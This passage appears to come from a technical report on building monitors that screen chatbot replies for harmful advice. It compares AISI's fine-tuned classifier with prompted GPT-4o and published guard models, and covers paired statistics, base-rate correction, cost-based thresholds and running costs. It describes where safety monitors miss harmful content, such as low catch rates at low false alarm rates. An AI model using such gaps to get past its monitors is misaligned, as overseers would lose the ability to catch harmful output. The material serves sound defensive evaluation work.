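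This formula treats the two models as if they had taken different tests. They took the same one, so a paired test is more informative. It sets aside the examples that both models got right or both got wrong, because those can't show which model is better. Let *b* be the number of examples that only the fine-tuned model got right and *c* the number that only GPT-4o got right. The lead is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

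SE = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*

Luettgau and colleagues don't report *b* and *c*. The totals of 18 and 31 errors allow several possibilities:

| Errors the models shared | *b* | *c* | 95% interval for the lead | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 13 | 0 | 1.4 to 4.5 points | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 21 | 8 | 0.6 to 5.3 points | 0.02 |
| 0 | 31 | 18 | −0.2 to 6.1 points | 0.09 |

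Different models often get the same hard examples wrong, so the last row is the least likely, and the lead was probably more than luck on this test. But neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs. AISI trained each model once with its final settings, and another run might have scored a point higher or lower. Luettgau and colleagues are suitably cautious when they discuss the comparison in detail, calling GPT-4o's score "descriptively lower" and concluding that fine-tuning lets a small model at least match it.

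### What the test left out

A larger test of the same kind would narrow the interval but provide little information about the cases that AISI excluded. Restoring the 110 level-2 examples would bring the two-class test back to 550, and GPT-4o would match the fine-tuned model if it got 13 more of the restored examples right than that model did. This could happen, since the two-class model was not trained on such cases. But GPT-4o might also do worse on them, and Luettgau and colleagues don't report a five-level score for it, which would help show which outcome is more likely.

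AISI had also removed the examples its experts disagreed on most. Neither model could reliably match the labels on those, so including them would have lowered both scores and probably narrowed the gap a little.

The fine-tuned model also had the advantage of learning from thousands of examples how AISI's experts distinguished mild from serious harm. GPT-4o had to work this out from its instructions, and Luettgau and colleagues don't specify whether those included the experts' rubric. A builder who trusts the experts can fairly count this advantage in favour of fine-tuning, unless the small model partly learned GPT-4's style instead.

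Finally, GPT-4o's prompt contained no examples. Adding a few (few-shot prompting) requires only a handful of labels, and a study of mental health texts suggests that it can make a large difference.

### Llama from 1 to 70 billion parameters

In *Comparative performance of large language models in emotional safety classification*, Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) tested Llama models of four sizes. They started with 15,869 posts about stress, depression and related problems from public collections. GPT-3.5 then wrote a safe, a borderline and an unsafe text from each post. Every unsafe text had to fit one of six categories, such as violence and hate, drugs, or suicide and self-harm.

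The texts are scenes generated by GPT-3.5, not chatbot replies. The team's preprint, *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025), reproduces the instructions, which asked for scenes that an image generator could draw. A borderline text might describe the narrator curled up alone in a dark room, and an unsafe one might describe the narrator crushing pills. Spotting danger in such a scene is easier than noticing that advice lacks a warning.

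In the first task, the models sorted texts into safe, borderline and unsafe. The few-shot prompt contained three labelled examples of each class.

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3B | 50.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 8B | 48.7% | 80.6% |
| Llama 70B | 66.1% | 87.4% |

With nine examples in its prompt, the 8B model gained 32 points and overtook the 70B model, which had no examples. GPT-4o had far less room to improve in AISI's test, but a 3-point gain would have closed the gap.

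In the second task, the models had to identify unsafe texts and name the category. Pinzuti and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B model for this, using low-rank adapters. They also trained DistilBERT, an older and much smaller language model. Only three categories had enough texts for repeated tests:

| Category | Llama 1B, fine-tuned | Llama 70B, few-shot | Llama 70B, zero-shot | DistilBERT, fine-tuned |
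|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 78% | 69.3% | 23.9% | 77% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 81% | 96.8% | 100% | 79.3% |
| Violence and hate | 99% | 79.9% | 73.6% | 95.5% |
| Average | 86% | 82.0% | 65.9% | 83.9% |

On average, the fine-tuned 1B model did slightly better than the prompted 70B model. Its lead came from drugs and violence, and it was 16 points behind on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are likely to matter most. The accuracies count a harmful text labelled safe and one put in the wrong harmful category as the same mistake, but only the first would get past a monitor. Many of the 70B model's zero-shot mistakes may be wrong categories. It labelled every suicide text correctly but only 24% of the drug texts, perhaps because it mistook scenes with pills for suicide attempts.

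Larger models were also more accurate when they had few examples and many categories to choose from. In a single few-shot run over all six categories, average accuracy rose from 21% for the 1B model to 45%, 60% and 72% for the larger ones. Some of these categories had 30 texts or fewer, so the individual scores are rough. The team found nearly the same trends in similar tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

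The study supports AISI's finding that a small model can gain a great deal from fine-tuning, but it shares some of the weaknesses of AISI's test. The fine-tuned model never had to judge borderline texts. A language model wrote and labelled all the texts, and three trainee psychotherapists who checked 210 of them agreed with about 85% of the labels. Pinzuti and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have picked up on GPT-3.5's style. DistilBERT's results also suggest this, since a model that old and small would probably have struggled if the task required much understanding. The team fine-tuned only the smallest Llama, so the study can't show whether a larger one would have gained as much.

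### The case for prompting

Prompting needs no training labels, whereas AISI's experts had to supply more than 13,000 grades. The builder still needs some expert labels to test the prompt, but a few hundred may be enough to start with.

A prompt is also easier to change than a fine-tuned model. If an operator decides that the chatbot should no longer suggest changing the dose of any medicine, someone can add a sentence to a prompted monitor's instructions and rerun the test. The builder of a fine-tuned monitor has to find the training examples that the new rule affects, relabel them, probably write more and train the model again. AISI's data covers medicine, mental health, careers and relationships, so if the chatbot started to give advice on pensions, the builder would also need new examples and experts who can grade them.

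Prompted monitors can also improve whenever a better model comes out. The 93% in AISI's comparison comes from the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, so it is a poor guide to what a prompted model can do in late 2026. A newer model could well close the 3-point gap. But small open models have improved too, and a builder can fine-tune a newer small model on the same labels.

A builder who replaces the model behind a prompt should repeat the test first, because the new model may apply the same instructions more strictly or more leniently.

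### Guards that read a written policy

Some recent guard models are trained for moderation but still let the operator set the policy in a prompt. OpenAI released two in October 2025, called gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It trained them to label text by reasoning from the policy they are given (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025). An operator could paste in AISI's rubric for careers advice and get verdicts straight away.

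OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the gpt-oss-safeguard models when the subject is too nuanced for a smaller classifier, when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier, or when explaining a label matters more than producing it quickly. Harmful advice often meets the first two conditions.

The published results are mixed. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger of these models scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. It also reports OpenAI's finding that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks. AISI had only a few thousand examples, so this finding doesn't show which approach would work better with a dataset of that size.

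*SafePro* (2026) found less encouraging results for guard models when it tested whether they could recognise unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, given a policy written for the test, did much better than Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed list of categories. But general-purpose large models prompted as judges were more accurate than either. *SafePro* attributes the gap to the guards' lack of specialist knowledge. This could matter for medical advice too, since a model can't apply a rule about dangerous drug combinations without knowing which ones are dangerous.

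Guards that read a policy can also be small. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents one with 4 billion parameters. On policies it had not seen in training, it scored 88.2, almost the same as the 88.8 of Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model more than six times its size with no special training for moderation. The developers built this test themselves, and it consists of user inputs. If the result also holds for chatbot replies, a builder could use a small model and still edit the policy.

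*AprielGuard* (2025) notes that gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy, so AprielGuard's developers had to write one to test it. When a comparison includes such a guard, a low score may therefore mean that the testers wrote a poor policy.

None of these tests used advice that professionals had graded. The studies of suicide risk and counselling described earlier are closer in subject, but one found high agreement between a language model and experts and the other found low agreement. They are not a firm basis for predicting how a current model, or a guard with a good policy, would perform on AISI's examples.

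### Why published guard models have a different target

Meta built Llama Guard 3 from the same 8-billion-parameter model as AISI's monitor, and one of its 14 categories is "Specialized Advice", so it seems an obvious alternative. Meta's description of the model defines this category as responses that "contain specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", or that present dangerous activities or objects as safe. Financial, medical or legal advice therefore fits the definition whether or not it is harmful, while AISI's scale measures how harmful the advice is.

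The examples below show how far the two can diverge. The verdicts are readings of the definitions, and neither model produced them.

| Reply | Llama Guard 3's advice category | AISI's harm scale |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly explains how long to wait between doses of a painkiller | Violation, since this is medical advice | Level 0 |
| Tells a user to stop an antidepressant today without asking a doctor | Violation | Probably level 3 or 4 |
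| Tells a user with no savings to resign before finding another job | Unclear, since this is mainly careers advice | Above 0, depending on the careers rubric |
| Tells a user to confront a violent partner alone | Violation if the reply presents this as safe | Probably level 3 or 4 |

A monitor that applied the category as written would block the correct answer about painkillers and might pass the bad advice about resigning. Careers and relationships make up 58% of the examples that AISI's experts graded, but the definition mentions neither. Llama Guard 3 has a separate category for replies that encourage self-harm or disordered eating, which covers some of the worst mental health advice but not replies that merely play down a serious symptom.

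The wording of a category doesn't reliably predict what Llama Guard 3 flags. In Cruz Filho and colleagues' test, it missed most of the prompts about harmful advice, so a builder can't assume that it blocks medical advice consistently.

Meta compared Llama Guard 3 with GPT-4 much as AISI compared its monitor with GPT-4o, giving GPT-4 Meta's categories in a zero-shot prompt. On English responses, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.939 and a false alarm rate of 4.0%, compared with 0.805 and 15.2% for GPT-4. Meta used its own test set and warns that any guard can be expected to do best on a test that matches its own policy.

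Other results suggest that the warning is justified. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 scored only 65.1 out of 100 on responses from other tests. That figure is a weighted F1, which averages the scores for safe and unsafe text in proportion to how common each is. It isn't strictly comparable with Meta's figure, but the drop is large. The score of AISI's monitor could drop similarly on advice that other experts graded with a different rubric. GPT-4o's score would probably change less because it wasn't trained on AISI's labels.

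### How to run a fair comparison

A fair test should use replies from the chatbot that the monitor will screen, and experts should grade them on all five levels. The builder should keep the middle cases and the disputed ones, and report results for each group as well as for the whole set. The builder should decide before training whether level 2 counts as harmful, so that this choice can't favour the model that does better. The test should include some topics that are missing from the training data. Every model should receive the same text, including the user's message if the live monitor will see it.

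The comparison should include the small model before and after fine-tuning, a current large model, and a guard model that takes a written policy as input. All the prompted models should get the experts' rubric. The large model should also be tested with a version of the prompt that adds worked examples from the training set. If a published guard model is included, its results should come with an explanation of how its categories differ from the rubric.

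A fair comparison puts as much effort into the prompts as into the fine-tuning. AISI allowed ten attempts to find good settings for each fine-tuned model, so the equivalent for prompting would be to try ten versions of each prompt and choose the best on the same validation set.

Accuracy is a poor basis for the final comparison, because it hides what kinds of error each model makes. Luettgau and colleagues give only total accuracy for GPT-4o and the fine-tuned model. Half of the 440 examples were harmful, so the errors could have fallen like this:

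| | Harmful replies missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 4 | 96% | 93.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 27 | 93% | 98.2% | 12.3% |

The split between the two kinds of error is invented, but the totals match the published results. In this case, GPT-4o would have let through ten fewer harmful replies than the fine-tuned model, despite its lower accuracy. It might just have flagged more of the doubtful replies, and the fine-tuned model might have caught as many harmful ones with a lower threshold for flagging.

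To compare a fine-tuned model with a prompted one, the builder adjusts each model's threshold on the validation set until both have the same false alarm rate, such as 2%, and then compares their catch rates on the test set. A realistic false alarm rate depends on how rare harmful advice is in live traffic. A fine-tuned model already produces a score to which a threshold can be applied. A prompted model can give a probability for the word "harmful", if the provider exposes it, or a rating from 0 to 100. Ratings tend to cluster on round numbers, so it may be impossible to match the false alarm rates exactly. In that case, the report should give each model's false alarm rate and catch rate.

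The test also has to be large enough. With a paired test, the number of harmful replies needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in catch rate is roughly

*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − δ²))² / δ²

Here δ is the difference between the catch rates, and *d* is the share of harmful replies that exactly one of the two models catches. Suppose one model catches 96% and the other 93%, with 5% caught only by the first and 2% only by the second. Then δ is 0.03, *d* is 0.07 and *n* is about 610, compared with the 220 harmful examples in AISI's two-class test. If the two models never missed the same reply, *d* would be 0.11 and the builder would need about 960 harmful examples.

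Finally, the builder should repeat the runs, since results can vary as much between prompts as between training runs. In the preprint by Pinzuti and colleagues, the 3B model with a few-shot prompt labelled 92% of the suicide texts correctly. In the published version, the figure is 48%. The published prompts put the examples in random order, which may explain the change, although the team reports that order had no significant effect. A builder could have reached opposite conclusions about the 3B model depending on which version they ran. Three or more training runs for the small model, and as many reorderings of the examples for the large one, would show whether the gap between the two models is bigger than the variation within each.

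## Setting the alarm threshold when harmful advice is rare

AISI's fine-tuned monitor got 96% of its test examples right, but half of those examples were harmful. Harmful advice is far rarer in live traffic. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that 0.09% of GPT-4o's replies in the trial were potentially harmful. This may be an underestimate, because they reviewed only the replies that the monitor had flagged. When harm is this rare, a monitor with 96% accuracy can raise dozens of false alarms for every harmful reply it catches.

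### What happens to a million replies

The published accuracy doesn't separate missed harm from false alarms, so the calculation below assumes the two error rates are equal, at 4% each. The monitor would then catch 96% of harmful advice.

At a base rate of 0.09%, a million replies contain 900 harmful ones and 999,100 safe ones. The monitor catches 864 of the harmful replies and misses 36. It also flags 4% of the safe ones, or 39,964. Only 864 of its 40,828 flags are correct, so its precision is about 2%. On the balanced test set, the same monitor would have a precision of 96%.

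With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the general formula is

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Because *b* is so small, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Safe replies flagged per million | Harmful replies caught per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 39,964 | 864 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 4,996 | 864 | 15% |
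| 0.1% | 999 | 864 | 46% |

The table keeps the catch rate at 96% in every row. Raising the threshold on a real monitor would lower both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, so reaching the bottom row without missing more harmful replies would take a better model.

A monitor that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.91% on these replies.

The result depends heavily on the test's even split between safe and harmful examples. The monitor's false alarm rate on the test was somewhere between zero, if all 18 errors were missed harm, and 8%, if all were false alarms. At 8%, precision in live traffic would be about 1%. Even no false alarms on the 220 safe test examples would prove little, because a monitor with a true false alarm rate of 1.4% has about a 5% chance of that result. In live traffic, that monitor would raise roughly 14,000 false alarms per million replies.

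The base rate is also uncertain, but even if harmful advice were ten times as common, precision at a 4% false alarm rate would still be only 18%.

False alarms also add up over a conversation. If each safe reply has the same independent chance *f* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in *n* safe replies is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation with 20 replies is 56% at a false alarm rate of 4% per reply, 10% at 0.5% and 2% at 0.1%. In practice, they are probably not independent. A monitor that reacts to any mention of stopping antidepressants may flag reply after reply in a conversation about that subject and nothing in one about job interviews. Fewer users would then see a false alarm, but those who did would see several, and some of them may be the users with the most serious problems.

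### What a score of 0.99 means in live traffic

A classifier's scores depend on how common harm was in its training data. Suppose a monitor is trained on equal numbers of harmful and safe replies, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. Among the replies in that mixture that it scores at 0.99, 99 would be harmful for every safe one. But live traffic has about 1,110 safe replies for every harmful one. Replies scored at 0.99 would then include 99 harmful ones for every 1,110 safe ones, so each would have about an 8% chance (99 / 1,209) of being harmful.

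*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the general method: multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its live share to its training share, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If *p* is the monitor's score, *b* is the harmful share of the training data and *b*′ is the base rate in live traffic, the corrected probability is

*p*′ = *p*(*b*′/*b*) / [*p*(*b*′/*b*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*′)/(1 − *b*)]

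For the score of 0.99, the steps are:

1. Multiply the harmful probability by its ratio: 0.99 × 0.0009 / 0.5 = 0.001782.
2. Multiply the safe probability by its ratio: 0.01 × 0.9991 / 0.5 = 0.019982.
3. Divide the first result by the sum of the two: 0.001782 / 0.021764 = 0.082.

Other scores shrink just as sharply:

| Score from balanced training | Corrected probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09% |
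| 0.9 | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 8% |
| 0.999 | 47% |
| 0.9999 | 90% |

When a monitor is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of harm equal to the base rate. A monitor that keeps the usual threshold of 0.5 therefore flags every reply that looks more likely than average to be harmful.

If the builder gave harmful examples extra weight during training, *b* has to include that weight. With 1,000 harmful examples at a weight of 7 and 49,000 safe ones at a weight of 1, the weighted harmful share is 7,000 / 56,000, or 12.5%, although only 2% of the examples are harmful.

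Training on a realistic mixture would avoid the correction, but it is rarely practical. A builder with 3,000 harmful examples would need about 3.3 million safe ones. It is easier to train on balanced data and correct the scores afterwards.

The correction gives the operator a probability that a reply is harmful, which they can use to set the threshold according to how serious a missed harmful reply is compared with a false alarm. It doesn't make the monitor better at telling harmful replies from safe ones, because it leaves the ranking of the replies unchanged. The operator therefore has the same catch rates and false alarm rates to choose from.

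### When the correction goes wrong

The formula assumes that only the proportions of harmful and safe replies differ between training and live use, while the distribution of replies within each class stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift.

AISI's data doesn't meet that condition, because the training examples were synthetic and left out level 2. Harmful live replies may therefore get lower scores than the harmful training examples. But many live replies only ask a question or express sympathy, and a monitor may be less likely to flag these than the safe advice in the test set. The live false alarm rate could therefore be well below 4%, but measuring it requires live replies.

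Scores can also be too extreme even before the base rate changes. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident, so a reply with a score of 0.99 had less than a 99% chance of being harmful. The guards' reliability also varied with which model wrote the replies, which is a concern for any monitor trained on one model's text and used on another's.

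The study found that temperature scaling helps. This method converts the score to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), divides that by a number *T* and converts the result back to a probability. The builder picks the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on validation examples. A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5.

Slight overconfidence matters when harm is rare. If the temperature *T* is 2, scaling lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.91. Correcting 0.91 for the base rate gives a probability of about 0.9%, compared with 8% without temperature scaling. The builder should fit *T* on validation data with the same balance as the training data, and scale the scores before correcting for the base rate.

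### Choosing a threshold from the two costs

Whether a precision as low as 2% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot writes another reply, the user waits a few seconds. If a clinician has to review the flagged reply, 40,000 false alarms per million replies would probably be too expensive.

Let *C*<sub>miss</sub> be the cost of showing a harmful reply to a user and *C*<sub>false</sub> the cost of flagging a safe one. For a reply with a corrected probability of harm *p*′, the expected costs are:

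- *p*′ × *C*<sub>miss</sub> if the monitor passes it
- (1 − *p*′) × *C*<sub>false</sub> if the monitor flags it

The monitor should flag the reply when flagging is cheaper, that is, when (1 − *p*′)*C*<sub>false</sub> is less than *p*′*C*<sub>miss</sub>. Solving for *p*′ gives the rule:

flag if *p*′ > *C*<sub>false</sub> / (*C*<sub>false</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>)

This is a special case of a rule that Elkan (2001) derived in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any decision between two classes. Only the relative severity of the two errors matters, so the operator can decide how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss without putting a price on an injury.

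Suppose an operator regenerates flagged replies and decides that one miss is as bad as 500 false alarms. The threshold is 1 / 501, or about 0.2%. Three replies arrive with scores of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99 from a monitor trained on balanced data:

| Score | Corrected probability | Expected cost of passing | Expected cost of flagging | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.14% | 0.7 | 1.0 | Pass |
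| 0.90 | 0.80% | 4.0 | 1.0 | Flag |
| 0.99 | 8.2% | 41 | 0.9 | Flag |

Penalties are measured relative to the penalty for one false alarm. The threshold converts to a score of about 0.69 on the monitor's original scale, so the application doesn't have to correct each score.

Suppose the operator instead sends flagged replies to a human reviewer, and each false alarm is 20 times as bad as a regeneration. One miss is then as bad as 25 false alarms, so the threshold rises to 1 / 26, or 3.8%, which corresponds to a score of about 0.98 on the original scale. The monitor would pass the reply that scored 0.90 and flag only the one that scored 0.99. A two-stage monitor, in which a more expensive model rechecks the flags, can reduce the number that reach the reviewer.

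Under this rule, after balanced training, the default threshold of 0.5 is right for this base rate only if one miss is as bad as about 1,110 false alarms. That could be reasonable when a false alarm means a short delay and a miss could mean a serious injury. An operator who keeps the default should check that they would accept that ratio.

Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same starting point. His example is a bank that refuses a loan. The bank's cash flow is the same whether or not the customer would have repaid, so a cost table that gives the two cases different values is wrong. Regenerating a reply likewise takes the same time whether the first version was harmful or safe. Counting the delay in both cases only moves the threshold in the first example from 1 / 501 to 1 / 500, but the change would matter more if a flag were nearly as bad as a miss.

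Some misses are also worse than others. Elkan gives the example of credit card fraud, where the loss from approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size. If a monitor predicts probabilities for all five harm levels, the operator can assign a larger loss to level 4 than to level 3. The expected loss from passing the reply is then the sum of each level's corrected probability times its loss.

### Comparing monitors at the same false alarm rate

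A builder choosing between monitors, whether fine-tuned or prompted, should compare their catch rates at the same false alarm rate, close to the one the operator will accept in live use. Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. AUC is less useful because it summarises performance across every threshold, including many that would flag a large share of safe replies.

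*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues that averages such as accuracy and AUC often don't show how well a detector works at very low false alarm rates. It cites research on attacks that try to identify the people whose data was used to train a model. Some of these attacks scored well on average accuracy but failed to identify anyone at realistic thresholds.

A guard model with a high AUC can still miss most harmful prompts when its false alarm rate is kept low. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested several published guard models on harmful prompts from three benchmarks. ShieldGemma, a guard with 9 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of the harmful prompts at a false alarm rate of 1%. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.99 and caught 93% at the same rate.

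ShieldGemma's catch rate also depended heavily on the safe prompts in the test. Llorente-Saguer used ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca and, separately, 250 prompts from XSTest, which are harmless but superficially resemble harmful requests. The ranges below cover the three sets of harmful prompts:

| Guard model | Catch rate at 1% false alarms, ordinary safe prompts | Catch rate at 1% false alarms, risky-looking safe prompts |
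|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 0.80–0.95 | 0.15–0.31 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.87–0.93 |
| WildGuard | 1.00 | 0.98–0.99 |

The harmful prompts were the same in both columns. ShieldGemma gave high scores to some of the safe prompts that looked risky, so keeping false alarms at 1% required a higher threshold, and most of the harmful prompts then scored below it.

The benchmarks contain single prompts in English, not chatbot replies that give advice, so the figures don't predict how well the guards would monitor advice. The figures are also less precise than they look, because two or three unusual prompts (one percent of 250) determine the threshold. Still, ShieldGemma's drop is too large and too consistent across the three benchmarks to dismiss.

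Other tests suggest that false alarm rates for other guards also depend on the choice of safe examples. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), two monitors of chatbot replies had false alarm rates of 0.01% and 0.04% on maths problems, programming exercises and other plainly harmless material. The best streaming versions of Qwen3Guard had about the same rates. In *Exstill* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard and two other versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless prompts written to sound harmful. The guard developed for that paper flagged 9.8%, while scoring within a point of the larger Qwen3Guard on harmful content. The two reports used different versions of Qwen3Guard and different kinds of text, so the difficulty of the safe examples explains only part of the gap.

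The ranking of guards can reverse. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, smaller versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma both blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries. This time ShieldGemma raised fewer false alarms, flagging 1.3% of safe queries compared with 6.4% for Llama Guard.

The test for an advice monitor should therefore include safe replies that resemble harmful ones, such as telling a user with a severe allergic reaction to stop a new medicine, or telling someone in an abusive relationship to cut off contact. An operator can collect more of these by having experts review the replies that an early version of the monitor flags. Any report of the results should describe the safe examples.

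### Which false alarm rate to fix, and how to measure it

Published comparisons often set the false-alarm rate at 1% or 5%. *ExpGuard*, for instance, reports catching 86.2% of harmful prompts from specialist fields at a 1% false-alarm rate. If a monitor performed as well on replies of which 0.09% were harmful, it would catch 776 harmful replies per million and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so 7% of its flags would be correct. An operator who needs most flags to be correct would have to compare monitors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or lower.

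The lowest false-alarm rate isn't always the best. Suppose one setting catches 96% of harmful replies with 4% false alarms, and another catches 80% with 0.1%. If 900 in every million replies are harmful, the second setting misses 144 more of them per million but avoids 38,965 false alarms. It is the better choice only if one miss is less bad than about 270 false alarms. An operator who regenerates flagged replies and considers a miss as bad as 500 false alarms should choose the first setting, while one who pays for human review and considers a miss as bad as 25 false alarms should choose the second.

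Measuring a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1% takes thousands of safe examples. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* safe replies, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies with no false alarms. To set a threshold at that rate, a builder could score 10,000 safe replies and choose the value that about ten of them exceed. Because ten is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

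Live traffic is a good source of safe replies because almost all of it is safe. But at AISI's base rate, a sample of 10,000 would contain about nine harmful replies, and a good monitor would score most of them near the top. Experts should check the highest-scoring replies and remove the harmful ones before the builder sets the threshold. Otherwise the threshold will be too high, and the monitor will miss harmful replies.

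Harmful replies are much harder to collect this way, because finding 200 would mean reading about 222,000 randomly sampled replies. Builders will usually have to estimate the catch rate from examples written for the purpose, so that estimate will be less certain than the one for the false alarm rate.

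## What a monitor costs to run

The monitor has to read every reply, although it flags only a small share of them. Running it takes memory to hold the model and computation to read each reply, and the user has to wait for the result. False alarms add more computation because the chatbot has to write those replies again. A fine-tuned monitor also has a one-off cost for expert labels.

### Memory and computation

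The memory for a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Most open models use 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so 8 billion parameters take about 16 GB. Storing the weights with fewer bits (quantisation) saves memory in proportion:

| Model size | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Operations to read 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB | 6 trillion |
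| 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 16 trillion |
| 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | 140 trillion |

At 16-bit precision, an 8B model fits on one 24 GB graphics card, while a 70B model needs at least two 80 GB cards. The server also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the replies and the number it processes at once.

The last column assumes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token, a common rule of thumb. A card that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would process 1,000 tokens in about 0.06 seconds with the 3B model, 0.16 seconds with the 8B model and 1.4 seconds with the 70B model.

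Quantisation rounds the weights, which shifts the monitor's scores slightly. A builder who quantises a model should therefore set its threshold again and repeat the test, especially if the false alarm rate has to be very low. Cruz Filho and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on an 8 GB card, which is too small for the model's 16-bit weights, and still processed a prompt about every 0.3 seconds.

### Why AISI may have chosen the 8B model

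AISI's 3B model was as accurate as its 8B model at separating safe advice from harmful advice, and needs 10 GB less memory. Luettgau and colleagues don't explain why they used the 8B model. It did slightly better on the five harm levels, which AISI tested first, so they may already have preferred it.

Cost probably didn't matter much to the team, which had eight H200 processors with 141 GB of memory each and ran a small trial. Harmful replies made up 0.09% of the total, and at least 22 participants would have received one without the monitor, so GPT-4o must have written at least about 24,000 replies. An 8B classifier that took 68 milliseconds per reply could check 25,000 of them in under half an hour.

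That speed comes from *RealGuard*, whose label-only classifiers took 29 ms per input with 1 billion parameters, 50 ms with 3 billion and 68 ms with 8 billion. Their F1 on chatbot responses was about 80 at all three sizes. Compared with an 8B monitor, a 3B monitor would cut memory by 63% but time by only 26%. For a busy service, a builder could reasonably start with the 3B model and move to 8B only if the larger model does better on unfamiliar topics and level 2 advice.

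### Measured speeds

Parameter counts are a poor guide to speed because the length of the monitor's answer matters too. These results from *RealGuard* are for inputs processed in batches of eight:

| Guard model | Parameters | Tokens generated | Time per input | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 3 | 29 ms | 65.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 3 | 62 ms | 64.4 |
| Label-only classifier | 8B | 15 | 68 ms | 79.9 |
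| GuardReasoner | 8B | 285 | 792 ms | 81.0 |

The three 8B models differ mainly in how much text they generate. Each extra token adds about 3 ms, so GuardReasoner, which explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, takes 27 times as long as Llama Guard 3. AISI's classification head avoids this delay because it returns its scores without generating any text.

Llama Guard 3 is fast, but it caught only 54% of the harmful responses. Llama Guard 4 took twice as long and caught 53%. These figures come from general safety tests that cover subjects such as violence and crime, so the catch rates for harmful advice could be quite different.

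The times in the table probably understate how long one user would wait. *RealGuard* gives 64 ms per input for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard but doesn't name the graphics card. *GLiGuard* tested the same guard on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre card with 80 GB of memory. In batches of eight, the guard handled 14 texts a second, or one every 71 ms, but a single text took between 423 and 486 ms. *RealGuard*'s 64 ms is close to the 71 ms, which suggests that its times are also batch times divided by eight. They are useful for working out how many cards a service needs, but a builder would need to measure the delay for single replies separately.

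Even a half-second delay is short compared with the time the chatbot takes to write its reply, which is six seconds for 300 tokens at 50 tokens a second.

### Smaller guards and ordinary processors

GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters and doesn't generate text. On an A100, its developers measured a latency of 26 ms for a 64-token text and 73 ms for a 1,024-token text. In batches of 16, it handled 253 texts a second, compared with 19 for the 8B Qwen3Guard.

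Its average F1 on responses was 82.7, just below Qwen3Guard's 84.1. But on responses from XSTest, which includes safe prompts that look risky, it scored 74.3 and Qwen3Guard scored 92.1. The developers list its sensitivity to harmless trigger words as a problem to fix. An advice monitor would run into this problem constantly, because safe and dangerous replies about medication use many of the same words.

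Some classifiers don't need a graphics card at all. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared several that work mainly from how often words and short phrases occur. The task was to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot break its rules. The first two classifiers below ran on ordinary processors and the other two on an A100:

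| Classifier | Time per prompt | Estimated cost per million prompts | F1 on familiar sources | Catch rate on new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 3.4 ms | $0.17 | 0.964 | 27% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 49 ms | $2.77 | 0.968 | 26% |
| Mamba, 0.13B parameters | 24 ms | $6.80 | 0.960 | 97.5% |
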